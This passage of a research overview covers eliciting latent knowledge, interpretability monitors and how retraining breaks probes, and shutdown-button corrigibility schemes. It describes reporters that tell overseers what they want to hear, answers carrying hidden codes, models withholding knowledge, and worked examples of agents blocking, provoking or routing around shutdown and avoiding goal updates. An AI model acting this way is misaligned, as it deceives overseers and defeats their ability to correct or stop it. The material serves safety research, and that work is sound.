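- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

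The human simulator and the translator both answer correctly when people can see what happened, so they do equally well in training unless the labels contain mistakes, in which case the simulator does better. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and a thief fools them in 20. The simulator matches every label, while the translator gives the true answer in those 20 cases, and those answers are scored as errors.

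The difference hardly matters until the predictor knows more than a person watching the video and finds ways of stealing the diamond that people can't detect. The translator then reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. The reporter's training is the same as before, and the predictor's forecasts are more accurate. More labels of the same kind won't help, because people can confidently label only cases where the two reporters agree.

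### Repairs and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues tried two kinds of repair: collecting better labels and penalising features that the human simulator should have. They rejected a repair if they could describe one plausible situation in which it would fail. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the organisation behind the report, then held a contest in early 2022. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. The last two rows of this table come from the contest:

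| Repair | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and labels the results | The reporter learns to reason as well as possible with human concepts, and still misses an attack based on physics nobody understands |
| AI assistants teach people new science before they label | Training a predictor may take far less computation than explaining what it has learned |
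| People adopt the most predictive model a search can find | That model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" |
| Penalise computation time | Simulating a person may be fast enough on the training cases |
| Penalise waiting for the predictor's final video | The predictor may work out what people will believe before it works out the truth |
| Penalise reporters that work with many predictors | The simulator can check for its own predictor and answer nonsense with any other |
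| Penalise inconsistent answers across cases | The reporter can learn to look consistent |
| Reward answers that help another AI reconstruct the predictor's state | The reporter can hide a code in answers that people can't check |
| Penalise sudden changes in the answer when the predictor's state barely changes | A tiny change in the state, like adding the word "not", may mean a large change in the world |

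A penalty on complexity is the most direct example of a repair that a better world model can undo. A human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only a way to find certain concepts in the predictor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simulator takes 1 million units to describe and the translator takes one unit for every 100 variables in the predictor. The penalty favours the translator when the predictor has 10 million variables, because the translator then takes only 100,000 units. If the predictor grows to 1 billion variables, the translator takes 10 million units and the penalty favours the simulator.

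One contest proposal tried to avoid this by training a reporter for a simple predictor, then adjusting the reporter in small steps as the predictor improved. If the first reporter is honest, each adjustment should be simpler than switching to a human simulator. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that develops a second method of prediction alongside the first. The new method contributes little at first, but the reporter would have to learn an entirely new translation for it, and simulating a person may be simpler. The reporter could then be honest about what the predictor learned through the old method and misleading about the rest.

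These counterexamples show that a repair could fail, not that it probably would. Christiano and colleagues thought their objection to consistency checks was far from conclusive, and they considered penalties on computation time more promising than most alternatives. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists even for the worst case.

### Where the research stands

Researchers have since built practical reporters for language models. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes language models that read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it. The reporters could extract a secret word from a model trained to give hints about the word without ever saying it. Training a reporter this way requires questions whose answers researchers already know, which is the central limitation in the vault problem.

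*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need known answers. One network turns a model's internal activity into text, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the text alone. Both train to make the reconstruction accurate, and it captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activity. When the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text describing a planned rhyme and fed the difference back into Claude Opus 4.6, the model dropped its original rhyme about half the time.

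This closely resembles the contest proposal to reward answers that help another AI reconstruct the predictor's state, and ARC's objection still applies, because text can allow accurate reconstruction without being true or even readable. To keep the text readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the networks on ordinary summaries and penalised text that drifted from that style. The text still contained false details, such as a particular king when the original passage had mentioned only a dynasty. The researchers also couldn't check directly whether the text reported the model's beliefs correctly. But it mentioned testing more often when the model was being tested than in real use, as one would expect if it reflected those beliefs.

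Other researchers train models to hide something and then try to recover it. In *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models*, tools that read a model's internal activity worked best in only one of three settings. In the other two, the best methods did not read internal activity. One such method is to write the first words of the model's answer for it. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model that withholds what it knows about vulnerabilities in code. Every elicitation method the researchers evaluated failed on it, although its written reasoning contained evidence of the answer. These tests are useful, but the researchers already know what the model is hiding, which nobody does in the vault example.

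*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* aims to overcome the limits of human judgement by training a model on labels from overseers of varying quality, then asking it to act as if an ideal overseer were judging it. ARC had considered a similar idea in its contest, but objected that the model might learn to predict what each grade of overseer would say, then behave badly when asked about a grade absent from its training data. In August 2026, Anthropic still listed eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

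ARC now hopes to explain step by step how neural networks produce their behaviour. Such an explanation might show that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The director also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

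## Whether learned concepts stay the same as models improve

A rule tied to a learned concept would be much easier to maintain if every good model of the world learned the same concepts. Engineers would still have to find the concept "person" in each new network, but they could count on it being there. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued from probability theory for something like this convergence, and a group at MIT has argued for it from measurements of neural networks.

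### Natural abstractions

Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that the world's structure makes certain summaries useful to many different kinds of minds. No one could track every molecule in a balloon, but temperature and pressure are enough to predict most of its effects on things around it. Very different minds should therefore arrive at the concept of temperature. If "tree" and "person" are summaries of the same kind, a capable AI will have those concepts too.

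Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned part of this into a theorem. Two agents make the same predictions about some observations, but they explain them with different *latents*, meaning variables that nobody observes directly. For two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$, a latent $\Lambda$ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once you know $\Lambda$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $\Lambda$ accounts for everything they have in common.
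- **Redundancy:** you can work out $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

The bias of a bent coin is an approximate example. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time and the two observations are batches of 1,000 flips, the batches are independent given the bias, and either one alone is enough to estimate the bias to within about 1.5 percentage points. With batches of ten flips, the typical error is about 14 points, so redundancy largely fails.

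To prove the exact case, suppose one agent's latent $\Lambda_A$ satisfies mediation and the other's $\Lambda_B$ satisfies redundancy, so that $\Lambda_B = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. Given $\Lambda_A$, the observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. Both equal $\Lambda_B$, so $\Lambda_B$ is independent of itself given $\Lambda_A$. A quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so $\Lambda_A$ determines $\Lambda_B$. If both latents meet both conditions, each agent can translate the other's concept exactly.

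Natural latents don't always exist. According to Wentworth and Lorell, an exact one exists only if the observations become independent once you know some quantity that each of them determines. Readings from two noisy thermometers in the same room don't meet this condition, because the room's temperature explains why they agree but neither reading gives it exactly.

A bigger difficulty for safety is that the theorem compares agents whose predictions already match, while a better world model makes different predictions. In the past data of the ventilation agent whose rule about air quality had several translations, carbon dioxide and oxygen levels each revealed the air quality and had nothing else in common, so air quality was a natural latent. A leaking carbon dioxide cylinder breaks the link between the two gases, so air quality is no longer a natural latent. The theorem therefore gives good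 reason to expect stable concepts in situations that both models predict well, but much less reason in situations that only the better model can foresee, which are where a safety rule is most likely to go wrong.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that as neural networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when the networks train on different kinds of data.

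They worked out why this would happen in an idealised world where every event produces exactly one picture and one caption. A network that learns which things occur together will give items $a$ and $b$ a similarity of

$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

plus a constant. If a kettle appears in 1% of scenes, a teacup in 2% and both in 0.4%, this is $\log 20$, or about 3. The frequencies are the same for pictures and captions, so a vision network and a language network arrive at the same number. Real captions leave out most of what a picture contains, which Huh and colleagues acknowledge as a limit.

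The main test in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" used pictures from Wikipedia for vision models and the matching captions for language models. For each picture and caption pair, it compared the ten most similar items according to each model and counted how many appeared on both lists. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was about 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared items out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1 shared items.

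Part of the wider evidence for convergence came from a measurement error. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that some similarity scores rise with a network's size even if nothing has converged. One popular score, *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), compares all the similarities among the test items at once. If the activity of two networks is independent noise across $d$ units, their CKA on $n$ items is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,000 items, this is 0.09 for networks with 100 units and 0.80 for networks with 4,000.

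Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling which item in one network corresponds to which item in the other, then measuring how much similarity remains by chance. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the overlap between neighbours still grows with model size after this correction, but the growth in CKA largely disappears. As models get larger, their representations become more similar in which items they place closest together, but there is little evidence that the overall arrangement becomes more similar too.

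This affects how engineers should tie a rule to a concept. If a line of situations running from harmless to harmful curls into a loose spiral, each situation keeps its nearest neighbours, but no straight cut separates the harmless half from the harmful half. A rule that compares a new situation with its nearest labelled examples would still work, but one that uses a single direction in the network's activity would fail. Shi and colleagues also found that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of agreement separately trained models reach reliably, so a change of training method is a reason to recheck the rule even if the new model is no larger.

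Networks may also be similar because of their architecture rather than what they learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found a CKA of 0.864 between untrained models, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. The paper concludes that much of the similarity comes from the architecture and that learning makes representations less alike. The second conclusion is less certain than the first because size can inflate CKA. The paper also found that models with similar representations of their inputs could still reason differently. If that is right, a concept such as "knife" should carry over between models more easily than "plan that would deceive the user".

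Two further criticisms concern what the scores mean. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that measured representations depend on the test data as well as the model, so two models whose representations match on encyclopedia pictures may differ on gas leaks. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an internal variable rises whenever an office gets stuffy, it could stand for carbon dioxide, for lack of oxygen, or for either one. Even if two networks shared this variable perfectly, a score based on correlations couldn't show which of these it stands for.

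### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Similarity scores compare whole representations, but a safety rule usually depends on one particular concept. Some of the earliest careful work on single concepts used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It was trained without human games, so any concepts it shared with human players must have come from its own play.

McGrath and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, fitted probes for human chess concepts at every layer of the network and at many points during training. The probes reliably reconstructed many of these concepts, and the concepts developed very consistently. This is probably the clearest evidence for the optimistic hypothesis, though the reconstructions tended to be incomplete.

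*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) studied AlphaZero on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. It used probes to measure whether the network encoded a concept, and added specially built positions to test whether the program could use that concept to win. By the end of training, the program could use all the winning concepts tested. It became able to use one of them, the bridge, about 60% of the way through training, but the network already contained information about the bridge before then. A probe can therefore detect a concept that doesn't yet affect what the agent does.

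The program did worse with a concept that people find useful but that rarely changes who wins. In 25% of the relevant tests at the end of training, it still played moves that could not affect the game. People can prove that these moves are pointless, but a player that is already winning loses nothing by making them. Many safety concepts are similar in that the task reward doesn't depend on them.

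AlphaZero also learned things that people hadn't. Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its network for concepts, represented as directions that separated its better choices from worse ones in complex positions. They kept only concepts that they could teach to another AI agent and that fitted patterns found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. They turned these concepts into puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters, who solved more of the puzzles after studying AlphaZero's moves.

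So a strong model can keep most human concepts and add others that people have no word for. A rule about material or king safety would still refer to concepts the model has, but it wouldn't cover a danger that the model represents only through a new concept. The grandmasters' improvement suggests that people can sometimes learn such a concept and write a rule about it. But only four players took part, and Schut and colleagues looked only for concepts that a sparse linear direction could represent.

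### Vision networks and the brain

If good models converge on human concepts, better vision networks should be better models of the visual system. For some years they were. Around 2014, researchers found that networks that recognised objects more accurately were also better at predicting activity in the inferotemporal cortex, an area of the primate brain that responds to objects.

The trend later reversed. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley and colleagues, 2023) compared networks with recordings from monkeys in three experiments. As networks became more accurate on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, they became worse at predicting the neurons' responses. Maps of activity across the cortex suggested that this happened because the networks relied on different visual features from the monkeys, and that the more accurate networks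 differed more. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) reported that the match between networks and primates had levelled off on some tests and was getting worse on others.

Evidence from language models seems more favourable to the hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies to test whether larger models, models trained on more tasks, and models that handle images as well as text match brain activity better. It concluded that the evidence broadly supports convergence. These studies used different measures from the work on monkeys, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

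The visual result doesn't have to be permanent. Linsley and colleagues removed the tradeoff by training networks to rely on the same parts of an image as people do. Designers who want a model to keep human-like concepts may have to train for that, because training for accuracy alone sometimes makes its concepts less human-like.

### What interpretability researchers found in late 2026

Until recently, most interpretability researchers believed that a language model's individual neurons each mixed too many concepts to be interpretable. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. If the network assigns concepts to neurons arbitrarily, a retrained network could assign them quite differently.

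In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. A neuron can be active in a positive or negative direction, and each direction is called a "pole". Cammarata estimated that in one open model, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

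Cammarata trained versions of one image network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found readable neurons at every size. Concepts divided as the network grew. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, whereas a larger one had separate neurons for many specific kinds. Suppose engineers tie a rule to the "car" neuron, and the next model has 20 neurons for 20 equally common kinds of car. If they move the rule to the single closest match, it will miss 95% of cars but still appear to work if they test it only on that one kind.

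Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and some researchers are unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considers the hypothesis little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published more careful measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model's expert layers raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Another model used these descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison passages were random text, which is fairly easy to rule out. Some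 neurons had several unrelated functions.

Those sparsity figures came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has many more neurons in total. Anyone monitoring a model neuron by neuron will therefore have more neurons to watch in each generation, even if every neuron is easy to interpret.

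Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Its contribution also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This stability within one model doesn't show whether the next model will have a matching neuron.

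Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team has made a similar move, towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text now support Anthropic's production monitors, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

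One of Lindsey's reasons for the shift is that overseers often read a model's written reasoning to find out what it is planning, and this safety mechanism is weakening as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that read a model's internal activity are therefore becoming more necessary, and it matters more whether they still work after the model is retrained.

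### How retraining affects a probe

Retraining can turn the direction that represents a concept. Suppose harmful and harmless situations are equally common and lie four standard deviations apart along that direction, with the same amount of noise in every direction. If the concept's direction turns by an angle $\theta$ and engineers keep the old probe, the separation it measures shrinks to $4\cos\theta$. Its accuracy is then $\Phi(2\cos\theta)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution:

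| Angle between old and new directions | Accuracy of the old probe |
|---|---|
| 0° | 97.7% |
| 45° | 92.1% |
| 60° | 84.1% |
| 80° | 63.6% |
| 90° | 50% |

A probe can lose half its signal, when the concept's direction has rotated by 60°, and still be right most of the time. A change in the average level of activity can also cause errors, even if the direction stays the same. If every reading falls by one standard deviation, overall accuracy is still 92%, but the share of harmful situations the probe misses rises from 2.3% to 15.9%.

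Fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further, probably changes concepts less than training a new one. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared fine-tuned models with the originals, including models that researchers had deliberately given hidden bad behaviour. It found that fine-tuning reused functions that neurons had acquired in the original training. This suggests that a probe fitted before fine-tuning may still work afterwards, though the paper did not test this directly.

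Part 2 also discusses *unlearning*, training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead. If a detector for that knowledge stops detecting it after unlearning, the model may still have it.

A model trained from scratch numbers its neurons differently, so an old probe is meaningless until someone converts it. One method is to fit a matrix $M$ that predicts the old model's activity from the new model's on the same inputs, so that $h_{\text{old}} \approx M h_{\text{new}}$. The old probe $w$ then becomes $M^\top w$, since

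$$w \cdot h_{\text{old}} \approx (M^\top w)\cdot h_{\text{new}}.$$

This is close to *model stitching*, in which researchers connect part of one network to part of another to test whether their representations are interchangeable. How well the conversion works depends on the inputs used to fit it. If those inputs contain no gas leaks, the fitting doesn't constrain how the converted probe responds to one.

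Text-based tools also need rebuilding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both halves of their translator as copies of the model they want to read, so a new model needs a new translator. The translator's explanations grew more informative as training proceeded for three Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, which suggests that the same method can work on new models.

With a larger model, a truth probe might reach 99% accuracy on labelled statements because the model represents truth more clearly, or because it represents what people believe more clearly, like the human simulator in the vault example. Rising accuracy on ordinary test statements therefore can't show that the probe has become safer.

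### What to recheck after retraining

Engineers can first run the old probe, converted if necessary, on the old labelled cases, recording missed harms separately from false alarms. They can then fit a fresh probe to the new model. If the fresh probe does well and the old one does badly, the concept's representation has moved and engineers can replace the probe. If both do badly, the new model may represent the concept less clearly, as happened with gravitational force in the more accurate orbit networks.

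The fresh probe needs a baseline, such as the score of the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the model. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probes and other tools can produce plausible results even on networks with random weights. If a probe scores 92% on the new model and 88% on the untrained copy, most of its accuracy comes from information already in the input rather than from what the model learned.

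Engineers should next check whether any concepts have divided. A test set labelled only "weapon" can hide the fact that a probe recognises guns but misses poisons, so they should report results for each kind of weapon, including kinds that the old model didn't distinguish. They should also change the activity along the probe's direction and see whether the agent's choices change, because a model can encode information before it can use it, as AlphaZero did with bridges. Finally, they need new labelled cases for situations that only the new model can represent, such as the carbon monoxide in the ventilation example.

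The tests of the Platonic hypothesis compare how models arrange ordinary pictures and text, while the AlphaZero studies follow concepts through the training of game-playing networks. None of these studies fits a probe for a concept such as injury or deception in one generation of a general-purpose model, applies it to the next, and measures how many harms it misses. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes world models in the strict sense, which predict the results of actions, as a largely unexplored area, and has begun to test whether training them to predict well makes their representations converge.

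## Mechanisms that rely on a false belief, and replacements that change preferences

A rule written in learned concepts can fail when those concepts change, while other mechanisms fail when the agent discovers one particular fact. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a case where an asteroid is heading for Earth and people want to deflect it with a laser. A low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser, because saving the Earth would have an enormous impact.

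### Two AIs and a laser

Their solution splits the job between two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice works out the x-coordinate for the laser and Bob works out the y-coordinate. Alice's goal and impact penalty count only the worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser has no y-coordinate and misses, so giving the correct x-coordinate has almost no impact and the penalty doesn't prevent it. Bob's goal and penalty likewise count only the worlds in which Alice is off. In reality both are on, and the laser hits the asteroid. If each AI has an independent 0.1% chance of failing to turn on, the plan works 99.8% of the time. Escaping would have a high impact even with Bob off, so the penalty still deters Alice from escaping.

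Alice can be almost certain that Bob is on without changing her behaviour, as long as there is some ordinary way for Bob to be off. The method breaks down if the AIs are robots that can see each other. Once Alice has seen Bob at work, she plans only for worlds in which Bob is off and something else explains what she saw. If the only other explanations are a faulty camera and a hologram, and the faulty camera is ten times as likely, Alice plans as if there were a 91% probability that the camera is faulty. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots to arrive at complicated explanations like these, and say that their behaviour is then likely to become undefined.

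They also considered letting Alice learn a general concept of low impact from the worlds with Bob off, then apply it everywhere. But the rule "nothing happens if Bob is off, and a nuclear war starts if Bob is on" fits those worlds perfectly. They found no easy way to rule out such concepts.

### Believing something false and having no stake

Strictly speaking, Alice has no false belief. Alice knows that Bob is probably on but has no stake in what happens then. *Utility vs Probability*, a 2015 post by Armstrong, shows how little this distinction can matter. Suppose Alice is comparing two actions. Let $\Delta_{\text{on}}$ be the advantage of the first if Bob is on, and $\Delta_{\text{off}}$ its advantage if Bob is off. Alice chooses the first action if

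$$w\,P(\text{on})\,\Delta_{\text{on}} + P(\text{off})\,\Delta_{\text{off}} > 0,$$

where $w$ is the weight on worlds with Bob on. Designers can set $w$ to zero by changing Alice's goal, or get the same choices by making Alice certain that Bob is off.

Armstrong preferred changing an agent's goal to giving it a false belief, because false beliefs may not be stable. When a commenter asked for one case where the two methods led to different behaviour, Armstrong admitted that his real reason was that the suggestions he had heard for false beliefs all seemed to fail. He then gave the better reason that anyone who changes one probability has to keep all the related probabilities consistent with it, whereas a changed goal is automatically consistent.

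If a safety mechanism relies on a false belief, a better world model is likely to correct the belief and remove the protection. A better world model can't correct a preference that gives some possibilities zero weight, because a preference isn't a belief. But it can still lead an agent with that preference to plan for the possibility that what it sees is a hologram.

Another kind of indifference avoids this by adding a constant to the agent's score instead of multiplying part of it by zero. The agent still cares what happens if people switch it off and what happens if they don't, but not which of the two occurs.

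### The compensating term

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person holding a detonator, ready to blow up an AI if it turned against people. An ordinary AI would first take control of the detonator, but an AI that valued being blown up exactly as much as continuing to run would have no reason to do so.

Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to the moment when the explosives may go off. Let $U(E_1)$ be their average value to the AI if the explosion happens and $U(E_0)$ their average value if it doesn't. Armstrong leaves the second group alone and changes the value $u$ of each world in the first group to

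$$v = u - U(E_1) + U(E_0).$$

The new average for the first group is $U(E_1) - U(E_1) + U(E_0) = U(E_0)$, the same as for the second.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, applied this to a shutdown button. The agent takes an action $a$, people press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. It maximises a task utility $U_N$ if they don't press, and a shutdown utility $U_S$ plus a correction $f(a)$ if they do. Making the two cases equally good on average requires

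$$f(a) = \mathbb E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a] - \mathbb E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a].$$

The correction doesn't depend on the agent's second action, so an agent that sees the button pressed still maximises $U_S$ by shutting down. The value of its first action $a$ is $\mathbb E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a]$, however likely a press is. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent therefore chooses its first action exactly as if it believed nobody would press the button. Unlike an agent that actually believed this, it doesn't have to explain away a press when it sees one.

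Suppose an agent assigns utility 10 to running and 2 to being shut down, people will press the shutdown button with probability 0.4, and blocking the button reduces its utility by 1. Without a correction, the agent's expected utility from leaving the button alone is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 2 = 6.8$.

| Added to the value of shutdown | Leave the button alone | Block it | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
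| 0 | 6.8 | 9 | Block |
| 5 | 8.8 | 9 | Block |
| 8 | 10 | 9 | Leave alone |

The correct addition is $10 - 2 = 8$. If designers had fixed the addition when the agent's model valued running at only 7, they would have set it to $7 - 2 = 5$, which would have become too small once the agent found better plans. Soares and colleagues make the same point with an agent that wins the lottery after its designers have balanced the two cases.

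An addition can also be too large. If the value of running falls to 4 and the addition stays at 8, shutdown is worth 10 and the agent wants people to press the button. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that can't press its own button might deliberately cause harm to get people to press it.

Small errors in the size of the addition matter more as manipulation becomes easier. In the example, any fixed addition between 5.5 and about 9.7 works if blocking the button or provoking a press lowers the agent's utility by 1. If a better world model lets the agent find ways to do either that lower its utility by only 0.1, the addition has to be between 7.75 and about 8.2.

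### Keeping the compensation up to date

The agent can keep the compensation up to date by recalculating it from its current estimates, which needn't be accurate. If it wrongly values running at 7 and shutdown at 2, it adds 5 to shutdown and still values the two equally. The method fails when the compensation is calculated from one model and the agent makes decisions using another. *Utility vs Probability* points out that designers can't set the compensation from outside, because the calculation needs the AI's own probabilities.

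Armstrong proved that the compensation can become more detailed as the agent's world model improves. Suppose running is worth 14 if a customer renews a contract and 6 if not, with equal probability, and shutdown is worth 2 either way. An agent that can't yet predict the renewal adds 8 to the value of shutdown. Once it can, it should add 12 in the first case and 4 in the second. These still average 8, so the earlier calculation was correct. But if the agent kept adding 8, it would block the button after a renewal and try to provoke a press after a cancellation.

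The proof assumes that the chance of the event doesn't depend on what happened before it. This is true of a quantum measurement but not of a person deciding whether to press a button. Armstrong also preferred a quantum measurement because, if the AI works out that the explosion is certain, $U(E_0)$ becomes an average over worlds that can't happen, and the formula divides zero by zero. The same could happen with a shutdown button if an agent predicts its operators so well that it becomes certain they will press it. When the agent is almost certain, its compensation would depend on the few strange worlds in which they don't press it, much as Alice's plans depend on holograms.

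### What indifference leaves out

An indifferent agent has no reason to make shutdown work well. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery. For the agent, continuing to run is worth 9.99 if the software stops the machines when people press the button, and 10 if the software ignores the button. If the machines kept going after a shutdown, the outcome would score −1,000 under $U_S$, but the compensation would rise to 1,010 and cancel this out. The agent therefore writes the software that ignores the button. Soares and colleagues proved that it won't give up any task value, however small, to prevent such harm. They note that Armstrong's version avoids this failure but still makes agents act as if they had incorrect beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles.

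The agent can also "manage the news". Suppose a fair coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected value of 5. The agent can build an arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so $\mathbb E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}]$ is 10, and the agent builds the arm. Better prediction should make this problem worse, because an agent that recognises bad outcomes earlier can tie more of them to the button.

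Soares and colleagues thought that using counterfactual reasoning instead of conditional probabilities might fix the second fault. The first seemed harder to fix because the compensation itself causes it. Indifference can still be useful for narrower purposes. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an indifferent agent that has no motive to manipulate how people select its values.

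### Scoring the agent as if it had refused

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts by giving the agent something that seems dangerous: a free option to reject any shutdown or change of goal that people send through the proper channel. With every action, the agent chooses to accept or reject such updates. Its score for action $a$ is then

$$R_C(a) = Q_G(a, \text{reject}) + \delta \text{ if it accepts}, \qquad R_C(a) = Q_G(a, \text{reject}) \text{ if it rejects}.$$

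Here $Q_G(a,\text{reject})$ is the long-run value the agent predicts under its original goal $G$ if it takes $a$ and rejects updates, and $\delta$ is a small bonus. The agent maximises only its score for the current step, so it gains nothing from protecting future scores. In the button example, with $\delta = 0.5$:

| Choice | Value under the original goal | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone, reject | 10 | 10 |
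| Leave the button alone, accept | 6.8 | 10.5 |
| Block the button, reject | 9 | 9 |
| Block the button, accept | 9 | 9.5 |

The agent has no reason to block because it can reject without a penalty, and accepting is better than rejecting because it earns the same score plus a bonus. If the estimated value of running were 7 instead of 10, the agent would make the same choice, with a top score of 7.5. Hudson notes that the incentive to accept holds however inaccurate the estimate is, as long as the same estimate is used for accepting and rejecting.

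The coin trick also stops working. The score is calculated as if the agent would ignore the button, so an arm that presses the button after tails doesn't prevent the loss. Building the arm is worth 5 minus its cost.

Hudson proved that the new goal gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates, and that the agent performs as well as it would under the original goal until somebody sends an update. Both results require that the original goal not include its own preservation as an end in itself. The performance result also requires that the environment respond to an action in the same way whichever goal the agent has. In a further result, which covers agents that the first agent builds, each update to a descendant needs the approval of all its ancestors, and a penalty deters the agent from building descendants that resist correction.

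A better world model doesn't weaken the agent's incentive to accept updates, but it could weaken other parts of the design. The agent avoids blocking the button only because blocking it lowers its utility. If it discovers a plan worth 10.2 that happens to cut the button's cable, it will choose that plan, which Hudson's definition allows because the agent isn't cutting the cable to avoid an update. Hudson therefore says that disrupting the update channel should substantially lower the agent's utility. The penalty on building resistant descendants needs a list of the actions that create them, and Hudson warns that an agent may look for technicalities that keep an action off the list. A more knowledgeable agent would probably find more of these technicalities.

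Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds. In the first, the agent had to cross a tile that sent a proper shutdown signal 90% of the time. When a second, improper shutdown tile was already disabled, the transformed agent accepted shutdown in 92% of 64 training runs, compared with 8% for a standard agent. In 80% of runs, an agent that had no option to reject shutdown instead pressed a button that disabled the tile.

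In the second gridworld, picking certain unripe fruit could trigger an update to the agent's goal. Where fruit was plentiful, the transformed agent accepted 98% of updates and the standard agent accepted 5%. An agent that couldn't reject updates learned to avoid the fruit that triggered them, picking 0.33 per run compared with the standard agent's 7.8. These results support the idea that an agent that can't refuse updates will look for other ways to avoid them. Hudson didn't vary the quality of the agents' world models, and hasn't yet shown that the method works with large language models.

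### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent a direct preference for waiting. The agent has five separate utilities, in order of priority:

1. waiting for a person's approval before acting
2. keeping the off-switch as usable as it would have been anyway
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding changes in what certain auxiliary goals could achieve, judged by the agent's beliefs about the world
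5. doing the task.

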